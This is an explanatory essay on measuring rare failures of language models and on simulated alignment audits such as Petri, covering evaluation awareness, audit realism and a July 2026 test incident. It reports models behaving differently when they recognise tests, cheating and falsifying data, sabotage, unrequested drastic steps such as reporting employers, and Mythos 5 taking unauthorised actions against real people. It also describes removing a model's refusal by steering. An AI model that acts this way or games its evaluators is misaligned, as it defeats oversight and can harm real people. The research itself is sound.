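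These experiments used models with one to four layers and a single token of output, so they are far from a test of whether a chatbot will help with a crime. Later studies use larger models and whole answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models get school maths problems wrong, using about 100,000 versions of each problem with different names and numbers. The errors were highly concentrated. On one problem, about 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's mistakes involved the fraction 2/7. By sampling such cases more often and correcting for the oversampling, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. They had to leave out combinations of model and problem with too few observed errors, which are the cases where a developer would most want help.

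Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also work in stages but need only a model's replies, so outsiders can test commercial models such as GPT-5.4. They estimated the probability of extremely long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts were token strings generated by a mathematical procedure, and the estimates varied a lot with the procedure's settings. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the estimates for comparing models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

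### Sampling harmful answers from an unsafe copy

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence because sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce that compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues first showed that checking a single answer per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model trained to refuse harmful requests, complied with 1.6 percent of 313 such requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of the requests.

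To estimate these probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the difference associated with refusing, and partly remove it as the copy writes. The copy produces harmful answers far more often. For k answers from the copy, the estimate for the original model is:

(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

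Here p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of writing answer xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the copy's, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a grader marks the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. The correction works as it does in accelerated driving tests. If the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy does so half the time, 500 answers from the original would probably include no harmful ones, while 500 from the copy would include about 250 harmful answers with an average weight of 1/5,000.

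The copy must stay fairly close to the original. If it writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, most of the weights will be close to zero and a few large ones will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word choices, or let the copy write only the opening words and have the original finish the answer. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

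The method generally matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers had contained nothing harmful. It therefore supports estimates of around 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but not the smallest ones the researchers report, such as 5 in a trillion. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

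Small changes in wording had very large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

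They then used these 7,725 rewrites to test forecasts for unseen queries. Let F be the share of test queries with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is:

1 − Fⁿ

They estimated F from a random 30 percent of the rewrites, and the forecasts closely matched the results for the other 70 percent. This was an easy test. Each request had 25 versions, so all 309 requests almost certainly appeared in both groups, and the queries in the second group were new only in wording. The second group was also only about twice as large as the first, while Jones and colleagues forecast to sets a hundred times larger.

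### Situations missing from the test

All of these methods estimate the probability of failure on queries from some chosen source. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes this probability as depending on each user's mix of requests and on what that user counts as a failure. A forecast based on all of a chatbot's traffic could therefore be accurate overall but badly wrong for a hospital that uses the chatbot only for questions about drugs.

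The methods also can't detect a failure that needs a situation missing from the source of test queries. If an agent deletes files only when a backup server is offline, and the server is online in every test, the elicitation probability may be zero in all of them, which leaves no near misses to extrapolate from. Importance sampling doesn't help either. Using an unsafe copy of the model changes the answers but not the queries, and no weight can correct for an input that the source never produces.

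Wu and Hilton suggest using a source broad enough to give every possible real input at least a small probability. This could in principle reveal a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test. But the dangerous inputs might then be so rare in the source that estimating the risk would require distinguishing an extremely small probability from zero, and nobody has shown that this is possible for a large model. As with the sycophantic GPT‑4o update, the methods also do not detect a failure that nobody has thought to score.

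## Simulated audits: invented users, invented tools and models that recognise tests

Developers want to know what a candidate model would do in situations that few chatbots have faced, such as finding evidence of fraud in an employer's files or reading an email saying that engineers are about to shut the model down. A company can't replay a situation that none of its users has ever been in, so developers have another language model invent one. That model plays the user and makes up the results of every tool, as in Nubank's simulations, but it works from a short description of a situation that may never have occurred. The candidate may also work out that the scene is fake.

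### How a Petri audit works

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for running these audits. A researcher first writes a *seed instruction*, a plain-English description of the situation to test. The situation might involve a fictional company whose AI assistant comes across signs of wrongdoing while summarising documents.

A language model called the auditor then plans the scenario. It writes a system prompt describing the candidate's job, invents tools, such as one for opening files and one for sending email, and writes the user's first message. When the candidate tries to open a file, the auditor makes up the contents. If the candidate emails a regulator, the auditor replies that the message has been sent, although there is no email system. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try another approach, or write the opening words of the candidate's reply. When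 the conversation ends, a third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and other faults.

Building such a test by hand means creating the fake company, running the models and reading the transcripts. Petri lets a researcher try out an idea with a few minutes' work. In Anthropic's first trial, which ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, several models tried to report their fictional employers to outsiders, some even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that these models were following the pattern of a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

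### What an audit score means

Developers now present audit scores as headline results. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model had shown a low level of misaligned behaviour in an automated assessment, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called it the company's "most aligned model to date" on its automated audit. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means that a model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

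The choice of scenarios largely determines the score. Suppose model X often resists being shut down but rarely flatters users, while model Y often flatters users but rarely resists shutdown. An audit made up mostly of shutdown scenarios would rate X as the riskier model.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in shutdown scenarios | 20% | 5% |
| Misbehaves in flattery scenarios | 2% | 10% |
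| Score on 80 shutdown and 20 flattery scenarios | 16.4% | 6% |
| Score on 20 shutdown and 80 flattery scenarios | 5.6% | 9% |

X looks nearly three times as bad as Y on the first set of scenarios and better than Y on the second. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which describes an expanded version with 181 seed instructions, warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because the share of scenarios that could bring out a given fault is "largely arbitrary". It says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Such comparisons are reasonable when one model does better on nearly every kind of scenario, but the ranking of models like X and Y depends on the same arbitrary mix of scenarios.

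To turn a score into a failure rate in use, a developer would have to multiply the failure rate in each kind of scenario by how often that scenario arises, then add the results. If one conversation in 10 million included a threat of shutdown, X's 20 percent failure rate would mean one failure in 50 million conversations. But nobody knows how often such scenarios will arise, or how often a household robot will meet each hazard.

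Running more audits of the same scenarios doesn't widen the range of situations tested. Anthropic ran all 181 seeds with two auditors and had three judges score each transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per model. Averaging these scores reduces the effect of any one auditor's or judge's quirks, but they still cover only 181 situations. A single bad transcript can be more useful than the average score, since it shows a failure that the developer can investigate.

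### How testers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to have a judge search the candidate's reasoning for remarks about being tested. These remarks have become more common. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during one stage of training for its o3 model, the share of safety tests in which the model reasoned that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The training in that stage aimed only to make the model more capable and contained no safety tests. A likely explanation is that rewarding a model for high scores teaches it to think about who is grading it.

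A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), an early study of whether models can tell tests from real use, Needham and colleagues asked models about a transcript afterwards. The answers are hard to interpret, because a model that suspects every transcript will catch every test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate genuine conversations for realism, and it was sometimes confident that they were tests.

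Kissane and colleagues therefore prefer a comparison like the one OpenAI used for its simulated coding tools. A judge model sees two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and tries to identify the audit. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it chooses wrongly. Because the judge is asked to look for an audit, this method probably overstates how often a model notices one while being audited, whereas counting the model's remarks about being tested understates it.

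The newest method examines the model's internal activity. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigating model with access to that activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audits scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

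cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The complaint is fair, since 43 percent is a large share of the audits, and a reader of the card can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse in them than it otherwise would have. For a smaller model, Sonnet 5, Anthropic did say that awareness had so far had only "modest behavioral effects", although the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier ones did.

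### Better behaviour or worse?

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the audits it mistakes for real use and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40 percent of the audits, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 3 percent. An otherwise identical successor that recognises 80 percent will have a measured rate of 1 percent and look three times as safe. But if the first model instead treats the tests it recognises as a game and misbehaves in 20 percent of them, its measured rate will be 11 percent, more than double its rate in real use.

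Sorting transcripts by whether the model voiced suspicion can't show which of these is happening, because the extreme scenarios that make models most suspicious are also the most likely to provoke bad behaviour. Researchers get better evidence by changing a model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

In several experiments, models behaved worse when they were less aware of being tested. One method of changing this awareness is *steering*, which strengthens or weakens a chosen pattern in a model's internal activity as it runs. Anthropic has found that some Claude models misbehave more when steering makes them less likely to mention a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a similar result from editing models' reasoning, where removing thoughts about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour and inserting them led to less.

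In a simpler experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and it suggests that a method for handling test awareness in one version may not suit the next.

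The evidence on Google's Gemini models points the other way. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) examined Gemini's reasoning in three sets of tests. In one, the model has 15 attempts to guess a number between 1 and 1,024 using hints that are wrong 30 percent of the time, and it can cheat by opening the file that contains the number. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described a scenario as a safety test or a trap, and more often than usual when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or role-play. In one run, its reasoning described the scenario as a classic test of AI ethics, but it still falsified the data and called the problem "an incredibly clever puzzle".

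Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that an audit often can't set either an upper or a lower limit on misbehaviour in use. If awareness of being tested only improved behaviour, a developer could treat the audited rate as a minimum. They admit that they have no causal evidence, and they chose the three tests because Gemini's results on them were striking. The benign reading also suits Gemini's developer. They point out, however, that a model inclined to see puzzles everywhere might also see them in real work.

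Lindner and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini agents for sabotage with Gram, a tool similar to Petri. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that making the environments more realistic and giving the model fewer nudges to misbehave cut the measured sabotage to nearly zero. Fewer nudges should reduce sabotage even in a model that never suspects a test, so the drop can't all be credited to realism.

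*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment that may explain much of the disagreement. Telling agents that they were being evaluated did not significantly change how well they did, but telling them what the evaluation was for changed it substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This is consistent with Gemini's behaviour. It is also consistent with peralice's result, because a line about measuring "agent behaviour" comes close to naming the purpose of the test. An auditor therefore needs to know what the candidate believes the test measures, which can't be learned by counting how often it mentions tests.

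If steering can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, testers could in principle use it to see how the model would behave once deployed. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model trained to add a certain kind of label to its code mainly during tests. With steering, the model wrote code in tests as it did in ordinary use. This is encouraging, but the habit was harmless, and the researchers knew what the steered model should do because they had trained the habit into it. With a real candidate, nobody knows this beforehand, and steering may itself cause misbehaviour.

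### Making audits look real

The obvious remedy is to make audits harder to recognise. Petri 2.0 added a filter that has the auditor rewrite implausible actions, and Anthropic also rewrote many of the seed instructions. On Claude models, the two changes together cut stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47 percent. Misbehaviour stayed at broadly similar rates for most models, though several took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Anthropic attributes this drop to some models missing the bait because it was too well hidden among ordinary material. A lower score after such a change therefore doesn't show that the earlier score was inflated, since the model may have missed the bait and so not been tested.

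Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from, so that it didn't have to invent them. They tested this in five scenarios where Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a program but couldn't pass one of the tests without cheating. The realism win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, and the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. This is only weak evidence that realism doesn't affect cheating, because a difference of 10 percentage points could easily go unnoticed with only 50 audits in each group, and the judge still spotted the audit in two-thirds of the pairs.

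With real materials alone, the win rate stayed near zero in a more dramatic scenario, in which the model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15 percent, and adding the real materials brought it to 19.3 percent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* distinguishes between awareness that comes from a badly faked environment, which a more realistic one can fix, and awareness that comes from the task itself, which may be unavoidable. Many of the risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably aren't yet doing, so a well-informed model has good reason to be suspicious when given such a task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the setting.

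Making the simulated users more convincing did little to make audits more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving the auditor a text generator that imitated messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. When the judge saw only the user's first message, the win rate rose from 23 to 47 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Over whole conversations, the win rate didn't improve. The judge's reasoning mentioned unnatural user behaviour in 7 percent of cases instead of 21 percent, but the judge still often noticed that the conversation had the neat shape of a story and dealt with a harmful subject. It also suspected genuine conversations about harmful subjects.

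The latest attempt, by Ahlqvist and colleagues, spends more computation on each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts four versions of its next action. A copy of the candidate criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks whichever of the two looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four remaining versions compete in a knockout and the auditor uses the winner. The table shows the results for 149 scenarios.

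| Candidate | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, extra computation | Score for concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |

The rise for Gemini doesn't fit the idea that realism makes Gemini models look better. But the method also changes the audit itself. The scenes became less blunt and developed more gradually, so the models faced different temptations. Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along with harm that was stated openly in ordinary audits, but went along with it when it was hidden in routine work. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour involved drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, which the realistic scenes rarely provoked. The audits also strayed further from their seed instructions, especially with GPT-5.5. A change in score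 can therefore mean that the model recognised the test less often or that the audit tested something else.

For coding tasks, the team also ran the candidate inside a real coding program such as Claude Code, while the auditor still invented the results of the candidate's commands. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9 to 21 percent. But even when the auditor recreated ordinary tasks from real sessions, neither method alone raised the win rate to 20 percent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so the environment still made the audits recognisable.

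The extra computation could instead be used for longer audits. When the team spent a similar amount on letting the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30, it found worse behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic. A developer looking for faults to fix would probably prefer the longer audits, while one worried that a candidate model is behaving well only because it recognises the test should prefer the realistic ones.

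### Audit scores and behaviour in use

A realism win rate measures how well a particular judge can tell an audit from a real conversation. The smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook ordinary Petri audits for the real conversation in 66 percent of pairs, and more refined ones in 83 percent. A rate above 50 percent means the judge finds the audit more convincing than the real conversation, so those audits can't be called realistic in any general sense. Even an audit that no model could detect would give the wrong failure rate if its scenarios were much more tempting than real work, so the scores still have to be compared with how models behave in use.

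No published study seems to have compared general Petri scores with rates of misbehaviour in use. Hsu and Arnesen come closest. They studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and compared safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. This should reassure anyone who feared that models behave well only when watched, but it is one company's study, and matching a test to a comparable real decision takes judgement. If the real decisions were easier, the gap would appear even in a model that never recognised a test.

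In July 2026, some models that the UK AI Security Institute was testing were able to act against real people and organisations outside the test, because the test environment was not closed off from the internet. Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents in its own tests.

The most serious behaviour in the institute's incident came from Mythos 5, which Anthropic's audit had rated about the same overall as Opus 4.8 only weeks earlier. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then used Petri to simulate 100 situations like the July incident, with no connection to real systems. Mythos 5 took the most serious unauthorised step in 60 percent of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8 percent. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue. Even so, the two models differed greatly in this kind of situation despite their similar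 overall scores. The institute knew to build these scenarios only because the incident had already happened.

Later Claude models did far better, with 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. They were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real. If awareness explained all of it, Mythos 5.1 must have recognised about 99.5 percent of the simulations and behaved as badly as Mythos 5 in the rest. That is less far-fetched than it sounds, because Opus 4.8 picked out ordinary audits 98 percent of the time in Ahlqvist and colleagues' comparisons. Some real improvement seems likely, but these scores can't establish it.

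GPT-6 Astra's score has the opposite problem. It took the unauthorised step in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it stated that its tools' results were made up, so it may have believed that nobody could be hurt. That is a weak excuse, because models are not good at telling when it is true. In July, Mythos 5 described the real people it was acting against as simulated. When the researchers reran the episode in simulation and added up to 16 clues that one of those people was real, the model still carried on in every run. Asked directly, it usually said that going ahead would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says it knows it is in a simulation.
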